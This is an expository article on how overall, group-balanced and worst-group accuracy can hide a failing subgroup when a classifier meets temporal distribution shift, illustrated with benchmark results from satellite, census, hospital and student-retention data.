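# Overall accuracy and subgroup accuracy as measures of a model's final-step performance under temporal distribution shift

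## What is measured when a model is tested on the latest data

Temporal distribution shift occurs when the data a predictive model receives come to differ over time from its training data. Almost every model in use faces some of this shift. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this year's. Developers commonly judge how well a model handles the shift by one number, its accuracy on the most recent data they have, which averages over all test examples. They could also use the same predictions to compute a separate accuracy for each region, age group or kind of input, and these accuracies can differ from the average and from each other.

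A hospital might want to predict which patients will return within 15 days of discharge. Each of its records from 2015 to 2023 pairs an input (age, diagnoses, treatments) with a label, the correct answer (whether the patient returned). A classifier is a model that picks from a fixed list of answers, such as "returns" and "does not return". Developers fit the classifier to training data and score it on test data, which they hold back from training. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose the hospital trains on records from 2015 to 2020 and tests on records from 2023. If its patients, treatments or admission habits changed in between, the test involves temporal distribution shift.

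This hospital is invented, but *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of dated datasets for testing models under shift, includes the same 15-day prediction task. The task's training records are from 2008 to 2013, and its test records are from later years.

### Three ways the data can change

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. A new satellite sensor is a plausible cause, since its pictures may look unlike older ones, yet a picture of a school still shows a school. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. A new sensor, WorldView-3, came online in 2014, during the years their images cover. Performance decayed gradually over the years rather than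 falling sharply when the sensor arrived, so they suspect other causes for most of the decline.

Outcome shift, also called concept drift, occurs when the same input comes to have a different correct answer. One of the *Wild-Time* tasks is to predict a scientific preprint's subject category from its title. The phrase "neural network attack" used to be popular mainly in computer security, but over time it became more common in machine learning. A classifier that learned the older association will keep labeling such titles as security, and training it on more old data would not correct this.

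Composition change is a change in each subgroup's share of the population. If patients over 75 were 5 per cent of the hospital's discharges in 2020 and 10 per cent in 2023, the composition has changed, even if older patients are as predictable as before. Yao and colleagues list changing patient demographics among the obstacles to using such models in hospitals. Much of the literature calls this subpopulation shift, which *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines as a change in the proportions of some subpopulations between training and deployment.

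In symbols, write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct answer. Covariate shift alters $P(x)$ and leaves $P(y \mid x)$ alone; outcome shift alters $P(y \mid x)$. For composition change it helps to write the data at time $t$ as a mixture of groups,

$$P_t = \sum_g p_{g,t}\, P_g ,$$

where $P_g$ describes the examples in group $g$ and $p_{g,t}$ is that group's share at time $t$. Pure composition change moves the shares and leaves every $P_g$ as it was.

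These categories overlap. When the input already reveals the group, for example through a patient's recorded age, pure composition change is a special case of covariate shift. It is still worth naming separately because it can change a model's overall score even when accuracy within every group stays the same. Real data usually mix several kinds of change, so a lower score on recent data does not by itself identify the cause.

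### Splitting the data by date

To test for temporal shift, developers pick a cut-off date, train the model on data from before it, and score the model on data from after it. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, calls this a time-stratified split. Final-step evaluation is a version of this that scores the model on the most recent period with labelled data, which may be some time before the present. For example, the hospital cannot yet score predictions for last week's discharges, because the 15 days have not passed.

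For the satellite task in *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues trained models on 76,863 images from before 2013, used images from 2013 to 2015 to choose the models' settings, and tested on 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. A neural network with ordinary training classified 53.0 per cent of the 2016-onwards images correctly, compared with 59.7 per cent of held-out images from the training years.

Test data from the same period or source as the training data are called in-distribution, and test data from a different one are out-of-distribution. The in-distribution score is the reference point, because a score of 53 per cent on its own could mean that the model has decayed or that the task is hard. *Drift Happens* (2026), a comparison of neural network designs under temporal shift, measures both kinds of score. It divides the data into time slices and sets aside 30 per cent of each slice for testing.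 For periods that overlap the training data, it tests the model only on the set-aside records. For later periods it uses every record, because none were used in training.

How wide to make the last step is a choice, and it affects the result. In the satellite task, accuracy was 53.0 per cent over the whole test period but 48.1 per cent on images from 2017 alone, the year furthest from the training data. (Some benchmarks, *Wild-Time* among them, average the scores of many test periods instead of reporting only the last.)

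The usual alternative is a random split, which shuffles all the records regardless of date and holds some back for testing. This is sound practice for many purposes, but under temporal shift it makes the test easier. Suppose the hospital has the same number of records from each of its nine years. After shuffling, about one ninth of the training records come from 2023, so the classifier has already been fitted to patients from the year in which its performance is in doubt. Only about one ninth of the test records come from 2023, so poor results for that year are averaged with results from eight earlier years.

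To isolate the effect of the training data, Koh and colleagues trained a second network on the same number of images, half from the original training years and half from 2013 to 2018, and tested it on the same later images. Accuracy rose from 53.0 to 57.4 per cent. A random split also lets a model train on data from the later years, so the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a year absent from its training data.

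The choice of split can also change which model looks best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) compared random splits with splits by time on tabular data from industry, such as insurance offers and delivery times. They kept the sizes of the training and test sets equal, and averaged over three splits of each kind and 15 random starting points. They concluded that random splits could give overly optimistic estimates of performance in use. The ranking of methods also changed, and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, lost part of its lead over simple neural networks when the test data came from a later period. One possible reason is that random splits let XGBoost use clues that link records close in time. The comparison measured prediction error and how well a model ranks cases, so its results can't be converted directly into points of accuracy.

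Many researchers cannot split their data by date because their datasets lack timestamps. Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks and judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 came with timestamps.

### Four scores from one set of predictions

Once the hospital has its classifier's predictions for 2023, it can summarise them in several ways. Let $n$ be the number of test patients, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, and $c_g$ the number in that group whose outcome the classifier predicted correctly. Subgroup accuracy is the share of correct answers within one group:

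$$a_g = \frac{c_g}{n_g}.$$

Overall accuracy is the share of correct answers among all test examples. It equals the average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by each group's share $p_g = n_g/n$ of the test set:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g c_g = \sum_g p_g\, a_g .$$

This identity holds when every example belongs to exactly one group. Group-balanced accuracy drops the weights and counts each of the $G$ groups equally, while worst-group accuracy keeps only the lowest value:

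$$B = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g , \qquad W = \min_g a_g .$$

Suppose the hospital discharged 1,000 patients in 2023 and sorts them by age. (How to choose the groups is a problem of its own.)

| Age group | Patients | Share of test set | Correct predictions | Subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 600 | 60% | 540 | 90% |
| 50 to 75 | 300 | 30% | 255 | 85% |
| Over 75 | 100 | 10% | 60 | 60% |
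| All patients | 1,000 | 100% | 855 | |

Overall accuracy is 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5 per cent. The weighted formula gives the same figure: 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 85.5. Group-balanced accuracy is (90 + 85 + 60) / 3, or about 78.3 per cent. Worst-group accuracy is 60 per cent, the model's accuracy on patients over 75.

The scores differ because they weight individual patients differently. One more correct prediction for a patient over 75 raises overall accuracy by 0.1 points, group-balanced accuracy by about 0.33 points and worst-group accuracy by a full point. One more for a patient under 50 also raises overall accuracy by 0.1 points, but it raises group-balanced accuracy by less than 0.06 points and doesn't change worst-group accuracy. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that overall accuracy is more sensitive to mistakes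 in large groups, so a model can score well on it while doing badly on a small group.

The formulas also show that overall accuracy can change when only the groups' shares change. Suppose the classifier had the same accuracy in each age group in 2020 as in 2023, but the three groups made up 65, 30 and 5 per cent of patients in 2020. Overall accuracy would then have been 87.0 per cent in 2020, and the fall to 85.5 per cent in 2023 would come entirely from the larger share of older patients. Group-balanced and worst-group accuracy would be the same in both years, since neither formula contains the shares.

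The names of these measures vary more than their formulas. Papers often call overall accuracy "average accuracy", which is easy to confuse with the average over groups. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for the group-balanced score and reserve "balanced accuracy" for a score that averages the accuracies for each possible correct answer. For the hospital, balanced accuracy would average the accuracy among patients who returned and the accuracy among patients who did not, whatever their age.

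### Standard training and group DRO

Developers can aim for a good overall score or a good worst-group score while they are still fitting the model. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training examples. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, write this as a sum over groups,

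$$\min_f \sum_g p_g\, L_g(f),$$

where $L_g(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$. It has the same form as overall accuracy, with the group shares as weights, and those shares reflect whoever happened to be in the data at the time of collection.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f).$$

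This also guards against the worst possible change in the mix of groups, because a weighted average of the groups' losses cannot exceed the largest of them. The method requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model can make predictions without one.

A low worst-group loss in training does not guarantee a high worst-group accuracy on new data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed why with large networks that can fit their training examples almost perfectly. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, so are both the average loss, which standard training minimises, and the worst-group loss, which group DRO minimises. On a task of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, both methods had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1 per cent. With a strong penalty that kept the networks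 from fitting the training data perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent and standard training 37.8 per cent.

Those photographs involved no change over time. Group DRO protects a model against composition change, meaning new proportions of the groups in its training data. If patients over 75 in 2023 have different illnesses from those in 2020, then $P_g$ itself has changed, and the protection no longer strictly applies.

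## How a steady overall score can hide a failing subgroup

Each group's share of the data can change between test dates, and so can the model's accuracy within each group. Overall accuracy depends on both, so a steady score can mean that little has changed or that large changes have cancelled each other out.

### Splitting a change in the overall score

With a date $t$ attached to each share and each subgroup accuracy, overall accuracy is $A_t = \sum_g p_{g,t}\,a_{g,t}$. Its change between date 1 and date 2 splits into two parts:

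$$A_2 - A_1 = \sum_g \bar p_g\,(a_{g,2}-a_{g,1}) \;+\; \sum_g \bar a_g\,(p_{g,2}-p_{g,1}).$$

A bar marks the average of the two dates. The first sum is the effect of changed subgroup accuracies, and the second is the effect of changed shares. Together they account for the whole change, with nothing left over. To see why, take a single group and multiply out the right-hand side of

$$p_2a_2 - p_1a_1 = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,(a_2-a_1) + \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\,(p_2-p_1).$$

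The terms $p_1a_2$ and $p_2a_1$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side. Summing over the groups gives the formula. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

In the hospital example, only the age groups' shares changed between 2020 and 2023, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is 90 × (−0.05) + 60 × 0.05 = −1.5 points, which is the entire fall in the overall score.

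Shares add up to one, so when one group's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks by the same amount. With only two groups, the second sum is the difference between their average accuracies multiplied by the change in the first group's share. A new mix of groups therefore changes the overall score a lot only if the groups differ greatly in accuracy and their shares shift substantially.

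Averaging the values from the two dates is a convention. An analyst could weight the accuracy changes by the old shares instead, but would then have to weight the share changes by the new accuracies, and the answer would depend on which date came first.

The split also depends on the choice of groups. Suppose accuracy on patients over 75 falls because more of them are now over 90, an age at which the classifier has always done badly. With three age groups, this counts as a fall in accuracy, but it would count as a change in shares if the over-90s had their own group. The formula alone doesn't identify the cause.

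### Dilution, offset and composition change

A subgroup's failure is easiest to miss when the subgroup is small. If a group makes up a tenth of the test set, a one-point change in its accuracy changes overall accuracy by only a tenth of a point. If the hospital's classifier dropped from 60 to 40 per cent on patients over 75, who make up a tenth of the test set, and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall from 85.5 to 83.5 per cent. If those patients were only 2 per cent of the test set, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is within the ordinary variation between training runs. When Koh and colleagues trained their satellite network three times from different random starting points, its overall accuracy on later images had a standard deviation of 0.55 points.

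If a developer ignores overall falls smaller than $d$ points, a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data can lose up to $d/p$ points unnoticed, even if no other group improves. With a tolerance of one point, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the data can lose up to 10 points, and one that makes up 2 per cent can lose up to 50.

An overall score also puts only a weak limit on how low a small group's accuracy can be. If a group's share of the test set is smaller than the overall error rate, the model could be wrong about every member. The hospital's error rate is 14.5 per cent, and patients over 75 make up 10 per cent of the test set. The classifier could get all of them wrong and still score 85.5 per cent overall if it was right about 95 per cent of the other patients.

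Gains in other subgroups can offset even the small drop that a failing subgroup causes in the overall score. Suppose accuracy on patients over 75 falls from 60 to 42 per cent while accuracy on patients under 50 rises from 90 to 93. The fall lowers the overall score by 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 points and the rise adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, so the overall score stays at 85.5. The 3-point gain offsets the 18-point fall because the younger group is six times as large.

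Composition change can do something stranger, which is to hide a decline in every group at once. Take a company whose classifier sorts customers' messages by topic, with these results at two dates:

| Messages | Earlier share | Earlier accuracy | Later share | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 70% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| In other languages | 30% | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| All messages | | 81% | | 84.7% |

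Accuracy has fallen in both groups, yet overall accuracy has risen by 3.7 points. The changed accuracies contribute 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−5) = −2.6 points. The changed shares contribute 89 × 0.2 − 57.5 × 0.2 = +6.3 points, because the easier messages now make up far more of the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The two scores that ignore the shares both reflect the decline, with group-balanced accuracy falling from 75 to 71.5 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 60 to 55.

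Bad predictions could themselves cause such a change in shares. If messages in other languages keep going to the wrong department, the people who write them may stop doing business with the company. The overall score would then rise partly because the classifier had driven away the customers it served worst.

### Satellite images of Africa

These examples are invented, but *WILDS* provides real figures for a satellite image task called FMoW-WILDS, named after the Functional Map of the World image collection it uses. Koh and colleagues scored their network overall and on each of five regions. The table gives their averages over three training runs and each region's share of the later test images, calculated from counts in *Suitability Filter* (2025), a study of how to judge a classifier on new, unlabeled data.

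| Region | Share of later test images | Accuracy, training years | Accuracy, 2016–2017 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 36.3% | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Europe | 26.5% | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 22.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Africa | 11.7% | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 3.0% | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| All images | | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |
| Worst region | | 58.3% | 32.3% | −26.0 |

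Accuracy in Africa more than halved. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have noticed a problem from the substantial 6.7-point drop, but would have had no reason to suspect that the network was now wrong about two thirds of African images.

The overall score understates the drop in Africa mainly because Africa supplied only 2,593 of the 22,108 later test images. Accuracy was 32.3 per cent on those images and about 56 per cent on the rest, so including Africa lowered the overall score by less than three points. If the network had kept its earlier accuracy in Africa and still scored about 56 per cent elsewhere, its overall score would have been about 57 per cent.

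The mix of regions also changed. Europe's share of the test images fell from 45 to 26 per cent, while the combined share of Africa and Oceania rose from at most 3.8 per cent to almost 15. These changes account for less than one point of the overall fall in accuracy, and lower accuracy within the regions accounts for the rest. The changed shares had little effect because Africa went from one of the two best regions to the worst, so its average accuracy across the two dates was not far below that of the other regions.

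Even the worst-region score understates what happened in Africa. It fell by 26.0 points, from 58.3 to 32.3, whereas accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8. The two numbers differ because they start from different places. In the training years the worst region was usually Europe, so the worst-region score compares Europe before with Africa after. (The 58.3 is slightly below Europe's own average of 58.4, apparently because the benchmark takes the lowest region in each training run before averaging.)

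This kind of understatement is built into the measure. Call the worst group at the later date $h$. At the earlier date the worst-group score was, by definition, no higher than $h$'s accuracy, so

$$W_1 - W_2 \;\le\; a_{h,1} - a_{h,2}.$$

Worst-group accuracy can never fall by more than the accuracy of the group that ends up worst. It can also stay the same when a group's accuracy falls. If accuracy in Africa had dropped from 69.1 to 59 per cent and the other regions had held steady, the worst-region score would not have changed. To detect a group's decline, developers have to compare its accuracy with its own accuracy at an earlier date.

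The regional gap also appeared only over time. On held-out images from the training years, the network did better in Africa than in Asia, Europe or the Americas, so an audit by region in 2013 would not have revealed a problem in Africa. *Suitability Filter* reports a rerun of the same training recipe, in which accuracy in Africa was 50.7 per cent on images from 2013 to 2015 and 33.5 per cent on images from 2016 and 2017. Koh and colleagues concluded that the large regional differences arose only from the combination of time and region, and a control in which they trained on some later images supports this conclusion. The figure for Africa from the training years is based on at most 432 images, so it is less certain than the later one, but sampling error would not plausibly produce a drop of 37 points.

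A shortage of training images does not seem to fully explain why accuracy is low in some regions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compared many classifiers on old and new data, found that the models it tested generally did worst on later images from Africa, the region with the second-fewest training images. But Oceania had the fewest, and it was the network's best region in both periods. Koh and colleagues suggested that buildings and land use in Oceania look more like those in regions with plentiful data, while Africa may be more distinct and may have changed more over the years.

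The rerun also gives scores by year for the three largest regions:

| Year | All regions | Europe | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60.3% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 61.1% |
| 2014 | 62.4% | 68.1% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| 2015 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| 2016 | 55.5% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 57.2% |
| 2017 | 48.6% | 46.6% | 59.5% | 52.9% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, with margins of error of up to about four points, so small changes mean little. The last two rows show all three effects. Between 2016 and 2017, accuracy fell by almost 12 points in Europe and by more than 4 in the Americas, but rose by 6 in Asia. The remaining images, nearly all from Africa and Oceania, increased from 11 to 25 per cent of the year's total. Accuracy on these images, calculated from the published counts and scores, fell from about 45 to about 32 per cent.

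By the formula, changes in the four groups' accuracies account for about 5.0 of the 6.8 points lost overall. The other 1.8 points, roughly a quarter of the sharp drop in the final year, come from changes in each region's share of the images. Attributing the whole drop to the network ageing by one more year would therefore overstate the ageing. Asia's improvement offset about half of Europe's effect on the overall score.

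These numbers all come from an image network of a kind that was standard in the late 2010s, and later models do much better. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, started from a far larger network pretrained on images paired with captions. With standard training, it reached 67.1 per cent overall on the later images and 47.6 per cent in the worst region. Both scores were about 15 points higher than in the original benchmark, but the gap between them barely narrowed, from 20.7 to 19.5 points. The paper's best method, which also uses each image's coordinates, raised the worst region to 55.8 per cent.

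### Census records with steady gaps

The accuracy gap between groups does not always widen over time. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. The main task is to use age, education, occupation and similar facts to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000. They trained a decision-tree-based model on nationwide records from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018.

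Accuracy fell slightly over the four years, while the difference between racial groups stayed almost constant. Ding and colleagues measured this difference in two ways. The first was the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, which researchers call a violation of demographic parity. A similar model trained and tested on 2018 records predicted a high income for White people more often than for Black people, by 17.7 percentage points. The second was the gap in the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model correctly identifies.

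The same pattern held in most of their other tasks, which concerned public health insurance, employment, moving house and commuting time. It also held for models they had adjusted to remove the gap. A model with equal rates of positive predictions in 2014 still had nearly equal rates in 2018. Moving a model from one state to another had much less predictable effects, and could raise or lower both accuracy and the gaps.

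Performance may be stable because these records change slowly. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023), a study of methods for guaranteeing that a model treats similar people alike, measured the distance between census datasets from different years, from 2015 to 2021, and from different places. It found a milder shift over time than over geography. The length of the period alone can't explain the stability, because the last satellite images also date from only about four years after the training data ended.

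The census results are weaker evidence about subgroup accuracy than they may seem, because neither gap is a difference in accuracy. Within one group, let $\pi$ be the share of people who really earn more than $50,000, $r$ the share for whom the model predicts it, and $s$ the true positive rate. The model is right about $\pi s$ high earners. It wrongly predicts a high income for $r - \pi s$ people, which leaves $1 - \pi - (r - \pi s)$ low earners whom it classifies correctly. Adding the two kinds of correct prediction gives the group's accuracy:

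$$a = 1 - \pi - r + 2\pi s.$$

Accuracy therefore depends on $\pi$ as well as on $r$ and $s$. As wages rise, more people pass a fixed threshold of $50,000. If this happens faster in one group than in another, their accuracies can diverge while both measured gaps stay constant. The gaps would also stay constant if $r$ or $s$ changed by the same amount in each group, because they are differences between groups.

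A hypothetical group has 1,000 people, 200 of whom have high incomes. A model predicts a high income for 200 people and is right about 150 of them. It makes 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Some years later there are still 200 high earners and 200 positive predictions, but only 100 of the predictions are right. Accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent, but a test of demographic parity would not detect the decline because the rate of positive predictions has not changed.

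A model can be more accurate for a subgroup than for the whole population and still treat that subgroup worse on the cases that matter to it. Ding and colleagues also examined UCI Adult, an older and very widely used census dataset from 1994. A simple model trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 was right for about 85 per cent of people overall, but for 91.4 per cent of Black people and 92.7 per cent of women. Because $50,000 was a very high income at the time, about 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women earned less, so predicting a low income for everyone in those groups would be right almost nine times out of ten. On a reconstruction of the same data, another model identified 58.0 per cent of White high earners but only 46.5 per cent of Black high earners.

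### Ten years of surgery in veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly and over a longer period in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracking subgroup accuracy itself with hospital records of 1.74 million operations on US military veterans. They trained three models, each a large collection of decision trees, on records from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then scored the unchanged models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by race (Black and White patients) and by sex.

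Overall accuracy fell in all three models, but the effect on each group varied by model. The readmission model got worse while the gap between Black and White patients stayed stable, much as in the census data. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap widened. That model was initially 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, so the first audit would not have shown that they were the group at risk.

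The results by sex show that the group for which accuracy declines most can also be the majority. In the 2013 test data, accuracy was higher for women by 12.5 points in the mortality model, 9.6 in the readmission model and 9.0 in the pneumonia model. These gaps then widened in all three models, so accuracy fell further for men. Men had about 91 per cent of the operations, so the overall score closely followed the decline in accuracy for men. Women's results differed from the overall trend, and the overall score understated the models' accuracy for them.

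The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of women's actual complications. In the 2013 test data, the share of readmissions caught was 13.8 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonia cases caught was 17.9 points lower. Women had fewer complications, and a model that predicts no complications scores well on a low-risk group. Like overall accuracy, a subgroup's accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on the group's harder cases.

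Whether the gap between the sexes grew or shrank also depended on the measure. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 5 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 5 per cent have the complication. The pneumonia model's calibration error was slightly larger for women at first. It then grew for men and held steady for women, which narrowed the gap. Over the same years, the gap in accuracy widened.

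The mix of patients also changed, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6 per cent in 2013 to 11.5 per cent in 2023. Given the mortality model's initial accuracy gap of 12.5 points, that change would add about half a point to overall accuracy (12.5 × 0.039), slightly masking the decline within the groups. The effect was much larger in the earlier example of the company's messages because the groups were about 30 points apart and a fifth of the total moved from one to the other.

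Davis and colleagues also tested a common remedy, but it did not always reverse the growth in accuracy gaps between subgroups. They monitored the models' calibration over the whole population and adjusted the predicted risks when it deteriorated. For the pneumonia model, this improved performance for both Black and White patients but did not close the new accuracy gap between them. For the readmission model, the adjustments returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to about its original size.

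They describe their study as exploratory. They tested many measures for trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a strict threshold for significance. They also could not follow patients who identified as neither Black nor White, because there were too few in each quarter. The widening gaps are therefore best read as examples of what can happen to a clinical model, rather than as a reliable count of the models and groups affected.

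### When groups change at different speeds

In the satellite, census and hospital results, accuracy diverges between groups in some cases and stays similar in others. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the kind of shift each group undergoes could explain this difference. They kept the test period fixed at the most recent one and varied how far back the training data went. Older records may teach a model relations that no longer hold, although developers often assume that more history improves it.

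They began with simulated data, where they could control each shift exactly. They generated 50 periods of 5,000 records each and trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. When only the inputs changed over time (covariate shift), longer training histories made almost no difference to performance for either group. But when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed for one group only (outcome shift), adding older records lowered performance for that group and gradually improved it for the stable group.

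The two groups share one set of weights, and training on older records pulls those weights towards the relation that still holds for the stable group. The stable group benefits from the extra data, but the changing group ends up with a model fitted to its past. Training on older records therefore causes both the gain and the loss in the offset described earlier.

Groups can also overlap, as with race and sex, and their effects then do not simply add up. In further simulations, the gap between the combined groups could shrink when the shifts along both attributes went in the same direction and grow when they went in opposite directions.

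The real data covered 1.3 million students who started at 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted whether a first-year student would re-enrol the following autumn. Yao, Tang and colleagues tested them on the 2021 students and extended the training data back year by year towards 2010. The longer history helped modestly at some colleges and made little difference at others, while at still others performance rose and then declined.

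They split the students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented racial minority, and estimated how much the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed in each group. The more unequal this change was, the larger the performance gap between groups tended to be. Unequal changes in the inputs alone had no detectable link with the gap. This agrees with the simulation, but the real-data result is a correlation, and the estimated change in the relation is hard to separate from changes in the inputs.

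No group was consistently the worst off across the colleges, so a state official who checked only minority men, for example, would have missed the failing group at some of these colleges. In the satellite task, however, one region had the worst results in almost every model.

Unlike the other results, these are measured in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the student data, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who re-enrolled above a randomly chosen one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Overall AUC also compares students from different groups with each other, so it is not a weighted average of the groups' AUCs, and the formula for splitting a change in accuracy does not apply. The study also compares models with different training histories on one test year rather than following one model as it ages. It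 supports the claim that unequal outcome shift can create a performance gap between groups at the final step, but it can't show how much of that gap an overall accuracy score would have hidden.

### How common hidden failure is

We cannot estimate from these cases how often a steady score hides a failing group, because they are not a random sample of models in use. Koh and colleagues assembled *WILDS* to study shifts that harm models, so a severe failure in one of its tasks is unsurprising. The census, hospital and college data are all large American datasets with records of race and sex, which many organisations lack. The measures also differ, and only the satellite and hospital studies followed subgroup accuracy over time.

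Overall accuracy did not stay perfectly level while a group collapsed in any of the real cases. It also fell in the satellite task and the hospital models, and the danger was that developers would misjudge the size of the problem or whom it affected. A completely hidden failure has so far been shown only through arithmetic and simulation. It is possible under the formula, and unequal outcome shift is a plausible cause.

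Published evaluations rarely include the subgroup scores needed to tell whether a steady overall score hides a failing subgroup. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, cites a survey of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any measure of fairness and most did not analyse performance across demographic groups. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that many radiology datasets contain little information about patients' age, sex or ethnicity, and that researchers typically score models by aggregate measures that can hide differences between groups.

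Missing reports could bias estimates of how often a steady overall score hides a failing subgroup, in either direction. Failures go unreported when nobody measures accuracy by group, which would make the problem look rarer than it is. But researchers who check the groups and find nothing unusual have less reason to publish, which would make it look more common. Estimating the frequency would require subgroup accuracies and group shares at several dates, from models chosen without regard to whether they had failed.

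## The final step compared with the whole period of use

A final-step score measures a model's accuracy in one period, usually the last of several in which people have relied on the model. The score is useful to developers deciding whether to keep using the model, because the latest period is normally the best guide to the next. But it leaves out the people whom the model failed earlier. It also doesn't show whether a group's accuracy is rising or falling, or who has stopped using the system.

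Suppose the hospital began using its classifier at the start of 2021 and scored it every year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the hospital discharges 1,000 patients a year and that their age mix never changes.

| Age group | Share | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 91% | 72% | 90% |
| 50 to 75 | 30% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 78% | 70% | 60% |
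| All patients | | 77.4% | 74.2% | 85.5% |

The classifier made 629 wrong predictions in three years, but only 145 of them in 2023. Patients aged 50 to 75 accounted for 255 of the errors, but only 45 in 2023, so a test in that year alone would show little of the classifier's earlier inaccuracy for this group. Accuracy for the over-75s fell every year, reaching 60 per cent in 2023, but that final figure alone doesn't show whether accuracy had fallen or risen.

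The grid also separates some measures with confusingly similar names. Worst-period accuracy is the lowest overall accuracy in any period, here 74.2 per cent in 2022. Worst-group accuracy at the final step is the lowest figure in the last column, 60 per cent. The lowest single cell is 50 per cent, for patients aged 50 to 75 in 2021. With $T$ for the final period,

$$\min_{g,t} a_{g,t} \;\le\; \min_t A_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{g,t} a_{g,t} \;\le\; \min_g a_{g,T}.$$

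The first inequality holds because each year's overall accuracy is a weighted average of the cells above it, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. A good worst-period score can therefore hide a failing group, just as a single overall score can.

### The fixed split and the data stream

Yao and colleagues offer two ways to test a model over several periods in *Wild-Time*. The fixed split is an ordinary split by date, with a separate score for each later period. If $R_t$ is the score in period $t$ and there are $m$ test periods, they report

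$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_t R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_t R_t .$$

"Worst" here means the worst period, regardless of how the model performed on any group of people within it. The average counts each period equally, much as group-balanced accuracy counts each group equally. In the benchmark's news task, 2018 has 3,890 of the 24,397 test headlines, so it would count for 16 per cent of a score that pooled all the headlines, but it counts for a third of the average over years.

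The data stream simulates developers who update their model regularly. They train it on the first period and test it on the next $K$ periods, then update it with the next period's data and test it on the $K$ periods after that. Yao and colleagues set $K$ to ten years for yearbook photographs, six for satellite images and three for news headlines. For each version, they take the average and the lowest score over its $K$ test periods, then average each of these across versions. The stream's "worst" score therefore reflects a typical bad period, and the averaging can hide one disastrous stretch.

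The fixed split suits a model that developers leave unchanged, and the last $R_t$ under this split is the final-step score. The table gives the accuracy of standard training under it.

| Task | Training years | Later periods, average | Later periods, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% | 63.1% |
| Satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 46.0% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
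| News headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| Preprint titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 44.1% |

In the last three tasks the worst period is within two points of the average, so it matters little which of the later periods a developer chooses. (The readmission task has only two later periods, each three years long.) The choice matters a great deal in the yearbook task, where the model learns to predict a student's recorded gender from photographs taken between 1930 and 1970 and is tested on photographs from 1971 to 2013. Accuracy did not decline steadily over those years. It was higher in 1991–1996, for example, than in 1981–1986, so a final test in 1996 would have missed the earlier low.

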